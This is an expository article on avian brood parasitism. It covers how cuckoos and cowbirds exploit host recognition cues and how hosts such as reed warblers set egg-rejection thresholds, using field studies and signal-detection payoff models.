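# Brood parasitism as adversarial exploitation of recognition cues

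## Brood parasites, their hosts and the cues that trigger parental care

A brood parasite is an animal that leaves its eggs for another animal, the host, to raise. Some insects and fishes breed this way, but the best-known brood parasites are birds. Some birds do it only occasionally, laying an egg in a neighbour's nest while raising a brood of their own. Others, called obligate brood parasites, never raise their own young, so they cannot reproduce unless birds of other species build the nest, incubate the eggs and feed the chicks.

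About 1% of bird species are brood parasites. *Quintuple parasitism of a great reed warbler nest by common cuckoos* gives the count as 102 species, found on every continent except Antarctica. Nearly 60 are cuckoos, according to *Host Exploitation by Cuckoos in China* (Liu and Yang, 2025). The others are the honeyguides, a group of African finches, the cowbirds of the Americas and one duck species. *Ecological uncertainty favours the diversification of host use in avian brood parasites* estimates that brood parasites use nearly 17% of all bird species as hosts.

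Feeney, Welbergen and Langmore (2014), in *Advances in the Study of Coevolution Between Avian Brood Parasites*, count seven separate origins of brood parasitism in birds, three of them within the cuckoo family. Carroll, Ricemeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic resources for comparative analyses of obligate avian brood parasitism*, dated these origins using DNA from 52 species. Cowbirds became parasitic most recently, between 1.6 and 4.5 million years ago, while the common cuckoo's lineage may have done so as early as 30 million years ago. All the parasites except the duck hatch helpless young. Feeney and colleagues suggest this is because helpless young take little effort to produce but a lot to raise, so a female that leaves the raising to other birds avoids most of the work.

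### A common cuckoo in a reed warbler nest

The reed warbler, a songbird slightly smaller than a sparrow, hangs its nest among reed stems. According to a University of Cambridge profile, Nicholas Davies has studied the warbler and its parasite, the common cuckoo, for more than thirty years at Wicken Fen, a wetland reserve in eastern England.

*Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) describes the cycle of cuckoo parasitism. A female cuckoo tends to favour one host species, and her eggs match that host's eggs more or less closely. Biologists call a line of females with the same host and egg type a gens (plural gentes). While a pair of warblers is laying, the cuckoo visits their nest late in the afternoon, removes one egg and lays her own in its place, all in under ten seconds. She lays about eight eggs in a season. Her egg needs one day less incubation than the warblers' eggs, so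 it hatches first. A few hours later the chick, still naked and blind, pushes any other eggs and chicks out of the nest. The warblers then feed it for about 20 days in the nest and another two weeks after it leaves, even as it grows to six times their weight. A parasite whose chick removes the other eggs and chicks and grows up alone is called an evicting parasite.

Warblers that accept a cuckoo egg lose their whole clutch. The cuckoo removes one of an average four eggs and her chick disposes of the other three, so Davies sets the payoff from acceptance at zero. The pair also spend about five weeks on the young cuckoo, time in which they might have nested again.

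Rates of parasitism vary widely. On Davies's fenland sites, cuckoos parasitised 22% of reed warbler nests in 1985 and 9% in 1986, while the rate across Britain was 6%. At Zhalong, a marsh in north-east China, the rate for a related host, the Oriental reed warbler, has ranged from 34% to 66% over the years (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023, *Why cuckoos remove host eggs*).

### A brown-headed cowbird beside host young

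The brown-headed cowbird of North America is a generalist. *Characteristics determining host suitability for a generalist parasite* cites a survey of nests of 34 potential host species, of which cowbirds had parasitised 18. The common cuckoo also has many hosts, 44 species in China alone by Liu and Yang's count, but its different gentes lay different eggs for different hosts. Cowbirds do not match their eggs to their hosts. Photographs in Popular Science's *Are you my baby?* show their speckled eggs in the nests of both the eastern meadowlark, whose eggs are hard to tell from the cowbird's, and the American robin, whose eggs are blue.

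Cowbird chicks do not evict host young. Dearborn and Lichtenstein (2002), in *Begging Behaviour and Host Exploitation in Parasitic Cowbirds*, describe them as typically growing up in mixed broods with host young, so they must compete for food. Cowbirds have an advantage because they hatch earlier and grow faster. Their necks also help. According to Audubon's *Necks Built for Begging Help Cowbird Chicks Outcompete Their Nestmates for Food*, Nick Antonson of Brown University and his team timed begging chicks and found that cowbirds could hold their heads up more than twice as long as prothonotary warblers, a common host.

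Cowbird nestlings benefit from sparing the host's young, even though the two are unrelated and compete for food. In *Brood parasitic cowbird nestlings use host young to procure resources*, Kilner, Madden and Hauber found that parents bring food faster when host nestlings are present, and that the cowbird takes enough of the extra food to grow more rapidly.

A cowbird's host may therefore still raise some of its own young, and large hosts lose fewer chicks than small ones. In the worst cases, the cowbird outcompetes its nestmates and they starve. Feeney and colleagues add that host nestlings raised with a cowbird generally weigh less when they leave the nest.

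It is less clear how much such losses matter beyond the single nest. William Feeney, quoted in Popular Science, points out that a parasite may ruin one breeding attempt, but that birds typically have more than one in their lives. But Cox, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *Declining Brown-Headed Cowbird (Molothrus ater) Populations Are Associated with Landscape-Specific Reductions*, count cowbirds among the causes of serious declines in many songbirds. Using 20 years of nest records from Missouri, they linked a fall in cowbird numbers to less parasitism and more host young. The two views are compatible, since a host can withstand an occasional lost brood much more easily than frequent ones.

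### Why parental care runs on cues

A parent bird cannot inspect kinship. When a warbler returns to its nest it can see shells of a certain colour and pattern, lying in a cup that it built itself. Some days later it sees gapes, the wide-open mouths of begging chicks, and it hears them call. Each of these is a cue, a perceptible feature that an animal uses to decide how to respond. (Biologists often class begging calls separately as signals, because begging evolved to influence parents, but for the parent's decision they work as cues like any other.)

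Birds recognise their young mainly by location, according to the evolutionary biologist Rosalyn Gloag, who puts the rule in Popular Science as "Is it my nest?" Davies and his colleague Michael Brooke found that hosts of the common cuckoo will accept any foreign chick in the nest. Sound can determine how hard the parents work. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, cite an experiment on great tits, which are not cuckoo hosts, in which parents fed their chicks more often when a loudspeaker played begging calls. The parents were responding to the sound, which is normally a reliable enough sign of hunger.

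A cue of this kind is a proxy for something valuable. It was reliable under past conditions, but it can be present when the valuable thing is not. For most of a bird's ancestors, an egg in the nest was almost always the owner's, so treating it as such was a good rule. The best evidence for this comes from birds that cuckoos cannot use. Some nest in holes that a cuckoo cannot enter, and others feed their chicks seeds, which do not suit a young cuckoo. Davies reports that when researchers put odd eggs in these birds' nests, the birds rejected few or none of them. They had no need of a stricter rule, which would sometimes have led them to throw out their own eggs. Many species that do suffer from cuckoos compare the eggs in the nest with a learned picture of their own. But that picture is also a proxy, made up of colour, markings and size, all of which another species can evolve to match.

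### Copying, exaggerating and avoiding inspection

The black cuckoo of southern Africa lays eggs that look like those of the shrikes that raise its young, and these shrikes reject eggs that look different. This is mimicry, a resemblance that evolved because it causes a receiver, the animal that perceives the cue, to mistake one thing for another. If two species lay similar eggs only because they share an ancestor, or because both need to hide their eggs from the same predators, the likeness is not mimicry. *Mimicry for all modalities* (2016) likewise makes the receiver's perception central to the definition, and concludes that imperfect mimicry should be the norm. A copy only has to be good enough to deceive the host, which may not require a close match.

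A parasite can also use a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated cue that draws a stronger response than the natural object does. In a well-known demonstration that involved no parasite, Baerends and Drent found that herring gulls preferred a model egg slightly larger and more finely speckled than their own. Davies remarks that cuckoo eggs tend to differ from host eggs in the same two ways. This suggests that cuckoo eggs may be supernormal stimuli, though a cuckoo is bigger than most of its hosts and might lay a bigger egg anyway.

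Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo is a clearer case of exaggeration among parasites. Its chick has a gape-coloured patch of skin on each wing, which it shows the host beside its real mouth. The host sees what looks like several hungry chicks and brings more food. Although each patch mimics a gape, the host brings food at a higher rate because of the number of gapes it sees.

Speed works differently, because it keeps evidence from the host. According to figures collected by Wang and colleagues, parasites usually lay an egg in three to ten seconds, while other birds take between 20 and 103 minutes. In their own videos of common cuckoos at Oriental reed warbler nests, laying took about 8.2 seconds on average when the owners were away and 5.3 seconds when they were present. Laying quickly protects the cuckoo from hosts, which attack and occasionally kill her, and it also makes the egg less likely to be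 rejected. When Davies and Brooke set a stuffed cuckoo on reed warbler nests, the warblers became more likely to reject a model egg, even one that matched their own. If the cuckoo comes and goes unseen, the warblers have only the egg to judge, and its location in their nest gives them no reason to reject it.

### Adversarial exploitation and passive mismatch

A parasite leaves descendants only if a host incubates its egg and feeds its chick. Parasites vary slightly in the colour of their eggs, the hour at which they lay and the way their chicks beg, and the variants that trigger more care from hosts become more common in the next generation. The exploitation is adversarial in the sense that the parasite succeeds through the host's mistakes, and selection favours traits that produce more of them. This happens without any intent to deceive, even when a chick heaves eggs out of the nest before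 its eyes have opened.

If this account is right, parasites should mimic host eggs only where hosts inspect them. Davies and Brooke found roughly this pattern across Europe. Most hosts of the common cuckoo reject eggs unlike their own, and the cuckoo gens that parasitises each of these hosts lays eggs that match reasonably well. The dunnock, a small brown songbird, does not reject foreign eggs. Its own eggs are clear turquoise blue, but the cuckoos that parasitise it lay pale brown eggs with dense spots.

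Another possible explanation for matching eggs is that they deceive other cuckoos. Two cuckoos sometimes use the same nest, and since only one chick can survive there, the second female would gain by removing the first one's egg. She might miss an egg that blends in with the clutch. For the common cuckoo this pressure looks weak, because second cuckoos visited only 14% of parasitised reed warbler nests, whereas the warblers rejected non-matching eggs at 69% of nests. It may be stronger in Australia, where researchers found no sign that hosts reject odd eggs, yet Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo lays a very close match. Selection by other cuckoos may have produced that match, in which case the copying would still be adversarial but would deceive rival cuckoos instead of hosts.

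Passive mismatch can affect the victim in the same way as exploitation. Birds that migrate at night sometimes fly towards lit buildings and towers, and some collide and die. An old response to a cue, light in a dark sky, no longer serves them. But lights don't reproduce, so confusing more birds does not make a type of light more common. If birds evolved to ignore artificial light, the lights would not evolve in response, and the problem would end. When hosts evolve to reject one kind of egg, however, parasites that lay another kind gain an advantage, so the problem continues. Feeney and colleagues cite a study of egg collections in which changes in the eggs of an African parasite, the cuckoo finch, and those of its host, the tawny-flanked prinia, closely tracked each other over 40 years. The evidence is correlational, but there would be no reason to expect such a pattern with a passive hazard.

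Cowbirds have spread through North America over the past two hundred years as people cleared the forests, and they must have met many hosts that their ancestors never used. They are well adapted to exploiting songbirds in general but have had little time to adapt to these new hosts in particular. Adaptation to one host may even put a parasite at a disadvantage in the nest of another. Tian and colleagues played the begging calls of common cuckoo chicks at the nests of barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use. The male swallows brought food less often than they did with no playback or with the calls of swallow chicks, though the cuckoo recordings were also slightly quieter.

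## How a host decides whether an egg is its own

To reject a foreign egg, a host has to look at the clutch, compare the eggs with some standard, judge whether any difference is large enough to matter, and then remove the egg or abandon the nest. Field researchers usually see only the outcome. They put a foreign egg in a nest and check the nest over about six days, recording a rejection if the egg has gone or the nest is cold, and an acceptance if the bird is still incubating the egg. An acceptance can therefore mean that the bird noticed no difference, that it noticed one and tolerated it, or that it recognised the egg as foreign and kept it anyway.

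### Inspecting the clutch

In *Egg‐Inspection Frequency Predicts Egg Recognition but Not Ejection in a Cuckoo Host*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) filmed Daurian redstarts to separate these possibilities. Common cuckoos parasitise these small songbirds in north-east China. The cameras ran before and after the researchers added a clay model of a cuckoo egg to the nest. In the hour before, females looked at the clutch about 9 times on average, for 13 seconds in all. In the hour after, they looked 15 times, for 24 seconds.

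The researchers treated pecking at the model egg as a sign that a female had recognised it as foreign, because redstarts never pecked at their own eggs. By this measure, 70 of 96 females recognised the model within two hours, and those that looked more often were more likely to do so. Looking more often may help a female spot the egg, but a female that has already noticed something odd may also look more often.

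Green-backed tits cannot inspect their eggs during laying, because the female keeps them covered with moss. In *Divergent Egg‐Rejection Strategies Between Laying and Incubation Periods in the Green‐Backed Tit*, Ye and Yang (2026) put a plain white finch egg into each of 16 nests at this stage. Every tit kept the egg until her clutch was complete, and then 15 of the 16 rejected it during incubation, when the eggs lie uncovered. When Ye and Yang added the same kind of egg to 13 other nests during incubation, 12 of the tits rejected it. The simplest explanation is that the tits had the same standards throughout but could not apply them to eggs they could not see. Ye and Yang think the moss hides the eggs from predators. Covering the eggs probably leads to little parasitism, since nobody has recorded a cuckoo using this species as a host.

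### A learned template

*Signal detection and optimal acceptance thresholds in avian brood parasite–host systems* (Ruiz-Raya and Soler, 2020) describes two ways, both proposed by Stephen Rothstein, in which a bird might pick out a foreign egg. The bird could throw out whichever egg looks least like the rest of the clutch, a rule called discordance. Or it could compare each egg with a template, a stored picture of its own eggs. The two rules usually lead to the same choice when a nest holds one foreign egg, but if most of the eggs were foreign, a bird that relied on discordance would throw out one of its own.

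Rothstein's experiments indicated that hosts recognize their own eggs and do not simply reject the minority type. Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi (1995), in *Constraints on egg discrimination and cuckoo–host co-evolution*, extended this test with great reed warblers in central Japan. At some nests they replaced each egg, soon after the female laid it, with a great reed warbler egg painted dark brown, until she had four brown eggs and none of her own.

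Early in the season, when more of the breeding females are experienced, 15 of 19 females rejected the brown eggs even though the eggs all matched each other. The other four sat on them for three days. Each of these females then got one of her own eggs back, and three of them threw out all four brown eggs within 36 hours. If they had been rejecting by discordance, removing whichever egg differed from the rest, they would have thrown out their own egg.

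Females that bred in mid-season were younger on average and did worse, with only 9 of 17 rejecting the all-brown clutch. Of the eight that incubated it, only one threw out the brown eggs after the researchers returned her own egg. Yet mid-season females could recognise a brown egg when they had seen their own. When the researchers let them lay normally and swapped one egg for a brown one on the fifth morning, 12 of 13 rejected it. In a second experiment with a paler brown egg, 22 of 32 mid-season females rejected it in their first nest of the season, compared with 20 of 22 that were renesting after incubating a clutch of their own.

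These results fit the idea that a female learns a template from her own eggs when she first breeds, but one prediction failed. A young female that saw only brown eggs should have learned brown as her own colour and rejected her real egg when it was returned, but none of these females did. Lotem and colleagues suggest that they saw their own eggs briefly before the swap, or that birds have an inborn tendency to learn eggs of roughly the right type.

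A long learning period helps a female recognize the full range of her own eggs. About a fifth of the great reed warbler clutches contained eggs of noticeably different shades, and young females laid more of these mixed clutches. A female that fixed her template on the first egg she laid might reject the others. But the longer she keeps learning new egg types, the greater the chance that she learns a cuckoo's egg as one of her own. This error, called misimprinting, would do far more harm if birds learned their chicks in the same way. Ruiz-Raya and Soler cite recent evidence that some hosts update the template at each breeding attempt.

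In *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?*, Yan, Wang and Liang (2025) tested whether a host could reject an egg when the nest held no other egg to compare it with. They placed one of three kinds of egg in each of 104 nests, either before the female had laid, after she had laid one egg (which they removed), or after she had laid several (of which they removed one). The table shows in how many nests the host rejected the egg.

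| Egg placed in the nest | Before laying | After one host egg | After several host eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain budgerigar egg | 12 of 12 | 10 of 10 | 13 of 15 |
| Budgerigar egg with painted black spots | 10 of 12 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 15 |
| Egg of another Oriental reed warbler | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The warblers did at least as well with none of their own eggs present as with several, so they must have used an internal template rather than relied on comparing eggs side by side. The bottom row also shows that they were not simply removing anything that turned up before laying began, which would require no template. Reed warblers in England do seem to follow that rule. Davies reports that they reject even well-matched eggs that appear too early. The researchers did not know which warblers had bred before, so the experiment cannot separate a learned template from an inborn one.

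### Which features count

A host could use an egg's colour, markings, size, shape, weight or smell to decide whether it is its own. *A Meta-Analysis of Avian Egg Traits Cueing Egg-Rejection Defenses Against Brood Parasitism* (Samaš, Hauber and Honza, 2021) pooled experiments that changed one feature at a time and compared the result with a control egg. Its main analysis covered 46 studies and 30 host species. Effects were expressed as Cohen's h, which measures the difference between two proportions. By convention, an h of 0.2 is small.

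Background colour had the largest effect, at 1.24. Spots and other markings came next at 0.69, followed by ultraviolet reflectance, which many birds can see, at 0.43. The effects of size, shape and material were small and may have been zero. In raw percentages, hosts in the colour experiments rejected 13% of control eggs and 56% of eggs with an altered colour. In the size experiments, they rejected 52% of control eggs and 60% of eggs with an altered size.

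This ranking partly reflects what experimenters chose to do. Painting a blue egg brown is arguably a bigger change than making an egg slightly rounder, and the analysis does not put the two on a common scale. The results for colour also varied widely between studies, even with outliers removed. Still, the order was much the same for cuckoo hosts and cowbird hosts. The researchers had expected cuckoo hosts to depend more on colour and markings, because those hosts have faced well-matched eggs for longer.

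Barn swallows lay white eggs with dark red spots, and the spots affect whether they accept an egg. In *Egg Spots Are Important Cues for Egg Recognition in Barn Swallows*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a white egg to each of 100 nests in one district of Hainan, an island in southern China. The eggs were real budgerigar eggs, models of the same size or round models, and about half of each kind had dark red spots drawn on with a marker pen. Swallows rejected the spotted eggs significantly less often than the plain ones (p = 0.023). A test at 22 nests in another district gave the same result, but it was barely significant (p = 0.049). The swallows rejected round eggs somewhat more often than the others, but the difference was not significant. The researchers counted an egg with clear peck marks as rejected even if it stayed in the nest, so the rejection rates partly measure recognition.

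A host can respond to the direction of a colour difference as well as its size. Ruiz-Raya and Soler describe experiments in which thrushes in Europe and North America rejected eggs browner than their own more readily than bluer ones, even when the difference in colour was equally large. Great reed warblers, common redstarts and a South American mockingbird show a similar bias. A parasite of such a host could lay eggs that are too blue with little risk of rejection.

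Colour and pattern also leave much of the variation in rejection unexplained. *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite* attributes 27% of the variation in 125 trials with tawny-flanked prinias to measured differences in colour and pattern. The figure for another African host, the red-faced cisticola, was 26%. Some of the remaining variation may come from unmeasured features, and some from differences in how much mismatch individual birds tolerate.

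### Setting the threshold

The great reed warblers in Japan rejected 62% of real cuckoo eggs, 74% of model cuckoo eggs, 79% of light brown eggs and 94% of dark brown eggs. If some birds always rejected foreign eggs and the rest never did, these rates should have been roughly equal. The steady rise suggests that almost every female can reject, and that each has an acceptance threshold, the largest difference from the template that she tolerates. The warblers also rejected eggs sooner when they differed more from their own, taking 1.5 days on average for dark brown eggs and 3.7 days for real cuckoo eggs. In *Factors determining the timing of host response towards parasitic eggs*, Huertas-Gómez, Honza and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency across experiments on many hosts.

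The theory of where a threshold should lie comes from signal detection, a branch of mathematics that engineers first developed to separate information from noise in communication systems. In 1989 the biologist Kern Reeve applied it to animals that must accept or reject others, such as wasps guarding a nest. *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models* (Scharf, Suarez and colleagues, 2020), a review co-written by Reeve, describes the central problem as balancing two errors.

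A host's own eggs vary, so even they differ a little from the template. Parasitic eggs usually differ more, but if they are good copies the two ranges overlap. Suppose the host rejects every egg whose difference from the template is greater than a threshold *t*. Let F(*t*) be the proportion of its own eggs that differ by *t* or less, and G(*t*) the same proportion for parasitic eggs. Then:

- false rejection rate (own eggs thrown out, or Type I errors) = 1 − F(*t*)
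- false acceptance rate (parasitic eggs kept, or Type II errors) = G(*t*)

A higher threshold makes the host more permissive, which lowers false rejection and raises false acceptance. Moving the threshold can never reduce both errors. Reducing both requires sharper perception or less overlap between host and parasite eggs, and some hosts reduce the overlap by laying eggs of a few distinct colour types.

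The best threshold depends on how common parasitic eggs are and on what each error costs. Let *q* be the chance that a given egg is parasitic, R the cost of rejecting an egg of one's own, and A the cost of accepting a parasitic egg. The expected loss per egg is:

(1 − *q*) × R × [1 − F(*t*)] + *q* × A × G(*t*)

Write f and g for the densities that correspond to F and G, that is, how common each degree of difference is among own eggs and among parasitic eggs. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the threshold at which

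g(*t*) / f(*t*) = [(1 − *q*) / *q*] × (R / A)

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more typical a given difference is of parasitic eggs than of the host's own. The right side is the prior odds that an egg is the host's own, multiplied by the ratio of the two costs. The host should reject an egg when its likelihood ratio exceeds the right side. If cuckoo eggs are rare enough, the host should keep even an egg that looks ten times more typical of a cuckoo than of the host. A single threshold of difference is the best rule only if the likelihood ratio rises steadily with difference, as it does in the example below.

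An example with invented numbers shows how strongly the rejection threshold depends on the risk of parasitism. Suppose a host's own eggs differ from its template by 2 units on average and cuckoo eggs by 4, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The host loses one egg by a false rejection and three by a false acceptance, because the cuckoo chick will destroy the other three eggs in a clutch of four. If cuckoos parasitise 20% of nests, one egg in 20 is a cuckoo's, so the odds that an egg is the host's own are 19 to 1. Multiplying these odds by the ratio of losses, one third, gives 6.3. The host should therefore reject an egg only if its difference from the template is at least 6.3 times as likely for a cuckoo egg as for a host egg, which puts the threshold at 3.9 units. The table compares this case with a lower and a higher risk.

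| Nests parasitised | Best threshold | Own eggs rejected | Cuckoo eggs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.7 | 0.3% | 77% |
| 20% | 3.9 | 2.7% | 47% |
| 80% | 3.1 | 13% | 20% |

The eggs and the host's eyesight are the same in every row. When cuckoos parasitize 20% of nests, even a host that follows the best possible rule accepts about half of all cuckoo eggs. Better mimicry increases that share. If the average cuckoo egg differed from the template by 3 units instead of 4, the best threshold at the same rate of parasitism would rise to 4.3, and the host would accept 91% of cuckoo eggs.

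Scharf and colleagues reviewed 361 papers that cited Reeve's original models. Of these, 45 used the models to make a prediction, and the results matched it in about 80% of cases, partly matched it in 11%, and contradicted it in 9%. Papers that cite a theory are not a neutral sample, and most of this literature concerns social insects. In a simple threshold model, a stricter threshold should both reduce false acceptance and increase false rejection, but a common failure was that only one of these errors changed.

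### Ejecting, deserting or accepting

A host that judges an egg to be foreign may eject it, desert the nest or bury the egg. Great reed warblers usually puncture a cuckoo egg, drink some of the contents and carry the shell away. Of 48 rejections of real cuckoo eggs in the Japanese study, 37 were ejections and 9 were desertions, and in two nests the female buried the egg under nest material. Some desertions followed failed ejection attempts in which an egg broke.

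Ejecting the cuckoo egg and abandoning the clutch are both worthwhile in this species. When hosts ejected the egg, successful nests produced an average of 3.3 young. When hosts kept it, nests produced none. At least 80% of females that lost or abandoned a clutch nested again, but their second clutches were about half an egg smaller, which may be why they prefer ejection.

Zheng and colleagues found that recognition did not always lead to ejection. Six redstarts pecked at the model egg and then kept it. Five of the six laid blue eggs, which the light blue model resembled, while females that laid pink eggs nearly always went on to eject it. The study reports the outcome for only 28 of the 70 females that pecked, so the six do not give a reliable rate. The amount of inspection did not predict ejection, but redstarts ejected the egg from 80 of the 89 nests that escaped predators, which left little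 variation to predict. At least ten of the females that ejected it had not pecked during filming, so some recognition evidently came later.

Stronger evidence comes from reed warblers in Britain. Lindholm (1999), in *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism*, describes birds at two sites with little or no parasitism pecking at solid model eggs, sometimes up to 100 times in half an hour. Those that pecked were no more likely to reject the egg than to keep it. At Wicken Fen, where cuckoos were active, birds that pecked at a model then rejected it. Lindholm also painted one of the warblers' own eggs brown at an unparasitised lake. The birds there rejected the painted egg more often than they rejected the models, probably because it was easier to break. They could tell that both were wrong, but put less work into removing them than the birds at Wicken Fen did.

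Weight may have a similar effect. Ruiz-Raya, Soler and colleagues (2015) reasoned in *Could a Factor That Does Not Affect Egg Recognition Influence the Decision* that a heavy egg is riskier to eject, and tested whether weight alone could make common blackbirds keep an egg they had recognised. In the one weight experiment that Samaš and colleagues list, hosts rejected 69% of control eggs and 50% of altered ones. With only 39 trials, that difference could easily be due to chance.

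### When rejection pays for a reed warbler

In 1996 Davies, Brooke and the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik calculated the payoffs of accepting or rejecting eggs for a reed warbler whose cuckoo lays a well-matched egg, measured as the number of host eggs left to develop. A warbler that accepts the eggs in its nest keeps all 4 of its own if no cuckoo comes and ends with 0 if one does.

A host that rejects an egg from a parasitised nest starts with 3 eggs of its own, because the cuckoo has taken one. In 30% of rejections it removes the wrong egg and leaves the cuckoo's in the nest, so its payoff is 0. In the other 70% it removes the cuckoo's egg but breaks an average of half an egg of its own, which leaves 2.5. Its expected payoff is therefore 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 eggs.

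In an unparasitised nest, a host gains nothing by rejecting an egg. The calculation assumes that the bird still makes a mistake 30% of the time and loses an average of 1.2 eggs when it does. That leaves an average of (0.7 × 4) + (0.3 × 2.8) = 3.64 eggs, which Davies rounds to 3.6.

| | No cuckoo egg | Cuckoo egg |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptor | 4 | 0 |
| Rejector | 3.64 | 1.75 |

If cuckoos parasitise a proportion *r* of nests, accepting and rejecting well-matched eggs work equally well for a warbler when 4(1 − *r*) = 3.64(1 − *r*) + 1.75*r*. This gives a break-even rate of about 17%. The published figure is 19% because it uses 3.64 rounded to 3.6. A warbler does better to reject well-matched eggs only when parasitism is above the break-even rate.

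Parasitism was above that rate on the fenland sites in 1985, but well below it there in 1986 and across Britain as a whole, so accepting an egg was usually the better choice. The warblers accepted 97% of well-matched model eggs and 81% of real cuckoo eggs.

The agreement depends heavily on the 30% error rate, which is an assumption for unparasitised nests. If the rate were 10% in both kinds of nest and everything else stayed the same, the break-even point would fall to about 5%, and most of the fenland warblers would have done better to reject. Lotem and colleagues put the rate of mistaken ejections at unparasitised great reed warbler nests below 14%, though that is a different species, and cuckoo eggs match its eggs less closely.

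Where cuckoos are rare, however, even a tiny error rate favours acceptance. In Lindholm's similar model, rejectors remove only 19% of cuckoo eggs. At 1% parasitism, a rejector would do worse than an acceptor if it mistakenly threw out one of its own eggs in more than about one in 190 unparasitised nests. Both models compare the payoffs of individual birds and do not include how quickly rejection would spread through a population.

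### How thresholds move with risk

The best choice changes with the rate of parasitism, so a warbler gains by adjusting to the cuckoos around it. When Davies and Brooke set stuffed cuckoos on reed warbler nests, warblers that had seen one rejected well-matched model eggs in 56% of trials, compared with 3% of trials without a stuffed cuckoo. Cuckoos also visit nests just to inspect them, so seeing one makes a cuckoo egg more likely but not certain. If it were certain, the payoffs would favour rejection every time.

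Real cuckoos may have less effect than stuffed ones. *Egg mimicry not the sight of a common cuckoo is the cue* used video of 70 great reed warbler nests to compare hosts that saw a cuckoo at the nest with hosts that did not. Seeing a cuckoo, even repeatedly, did not make hosts more likely to reject the egg. Rejection depended on how closely the cuckoo egg's background colour matched the host's own eggs. Great reed warblers may differ from reed warblers in this respect, but a stuffed bird that stays on the nest is also a more persistent cue than a cuckoo that leaves within seconds.

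The long record from Wicken Fen, which does not depend on stuffed birds, shows that parasitism there fell from 22% of nests in 1985 to between 2% and 6% in 1995–1997. Over the same period, the share of nests where reed warblers rejected a poorly matched model egg fell from 75% to 25%. Davies reports calculations that the drop in rejection was too fast for genetic change, which suggests that individual birds were responding to the decline in cuckoos. Rejection also falls within each season, as cuckoos finish laying before the warblers do.

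Lindholm tested four British reed warbler populations within about 300 kilometres of each other and found that rejection was also more common in places with more parasitism. The parasitism rates were 0%, 0%, 0.3% and 9%. Reed warblers breed nearly 50 kilometres from their birthplace on average, so the populations probably share most of their genes.

It is less clear how the birds know the local risk. Lindholm showed stuffed cuckoos to warblers at the lake with no parasitism and at the site with 0.3% parasitism, and egg rejection did not rise. At the lake she also put a stuffed cuckoo in the reeds for several hours a day and played cuckoo calls, again without effect. She suggests that the warblers at Wicken Fen responded to a stuffed cuckoo because real ones had already put them on alert.

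The stage of breeding should matter too. A cuckoo egg that arrives well into incubation may not hatch, so the host gains less by taking the risk of ejecting it. Red-whiskered bulbuls reject more often during laying than during incubation, but Ye and Yang also cite work on five other songbirds that found little difference. The green-backed tits in their own study reject more often during incubation because they cannot see the eggs until laying is over, a reason unrelated to risk.

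A foreign egg can be evidence that a nest is at risk of parasitism. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event*, tested this with grey bushchats in south-west China, where both the bushchats and their cuckoos lay blue eggs. The birds rejected a white finch egg at 14 of 15 nests but a blue model egg at only 1 of 18. At 11 other nests, the researchers added a white egg, waited for the bushchats to reject it and then added a blue model. The birds rejected the blue model at 6 of these nests.

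The threshold rule predicts this if hosts take a white egg as a sign that a parasite is nearby. The bushchats that received both eggs had all rejected the white one, so they may have been stricter to begin with. But nearly all bushchats reject white eggs, so this can explain little of the difference. Timing is harder to rule out, because the blue egg came later in incubation at these nests, when the birds had had longer to learn their own eggs. Too few bushchats kept the white egg for Li and colleagues to see how they would have treated a blue one at the same stage.

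## How parasites get an egg into the nest and past inspection

Hosts reject more eggs when they are on alert, so a parasite must lay without arousing suspicion and produce an egg that looks right.

### The laying visit

A common cuckoo often watches a nest from a hidden or distant perch before she glides down to lay. Davies and Brooke tested parts of her laying routine by putting model eggs in reed warbler nests and varying the details. The warblers rejected models that did not match their own eggs or that appeared too early. Davies reports that they also rejected more matching models at dawn, when they lay, than in the afternoon, when they are often away from the nest. Seeing a stuffed cuckoo also made them reject more eggs. In each comparison, the cuckoo's actual habit led to the least rejection.

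Taking a host egg does not fit this pattern. The experiments gave no sign that hosts notice an extra egg, so the cuckoo is probably not removing one to keep the clutch size the same. Yet when Jelínek, Šulc and colleagues monitored almost 200 great reed warbler nests in the Czech Republic, every cuckoo they filmed tried to remove an egg, even under attack, according to a summary by the British Ornithologists' Union (BOU). The cuckoo may take the egg for food, to leave a smaller clutch that the host can incubate properly, or to get rid of an egg that another cuckoo laid earlier.

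From the Czech videos, Jelínek and colleagues also conclude that cuckoos lay fast more because of host aggression than to avoid detection. Cuckoos that the warblers had not noticed took 10 to 50 seconds and then stayed near the nest, while those under attack took 4 to 26 seconds and left at once. If speed served mainly to avoid detection, the unnoticed cuckoos should have hurried away too. Aggression may matter especially with great reed warblers, since the video study described earlier found that seeing a cuckoo did not make them more likely to reject eggs. A cuckoo that uses this host has to avoid injury but may have little else to fear from being seen. Reed warblers do reject more eggs, at least after seeing a stuffed cuckoo, so secrecy should matter more at their nests.

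### Matching the host's eggs

Common cuckoos lay at least fifteen distinct types of egg in Europe, where their main hosts include warblers, pipits, wagtails, shrikes and buntings. *Ecological Context Constrains Host‐Associated Genetic Structure in the Common Cuckoo* (Go, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes cuckoos in mainland South Korea that lay blue eggs closely matching those of the vinous-throated parrotbill, a small songbird that rejects eggs unlike its own. On Jeju Island, where parrotbills do not breed, the cuckoos use meadow buntings and lay whitish eggs that match the buntings' pale ones. Other copies are less exact, and *Common cuckoo females remove more conspicuous eggs during parasitism* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) cites measurements of reflected light in which cuckoo eggs are usually brighter than the host's.

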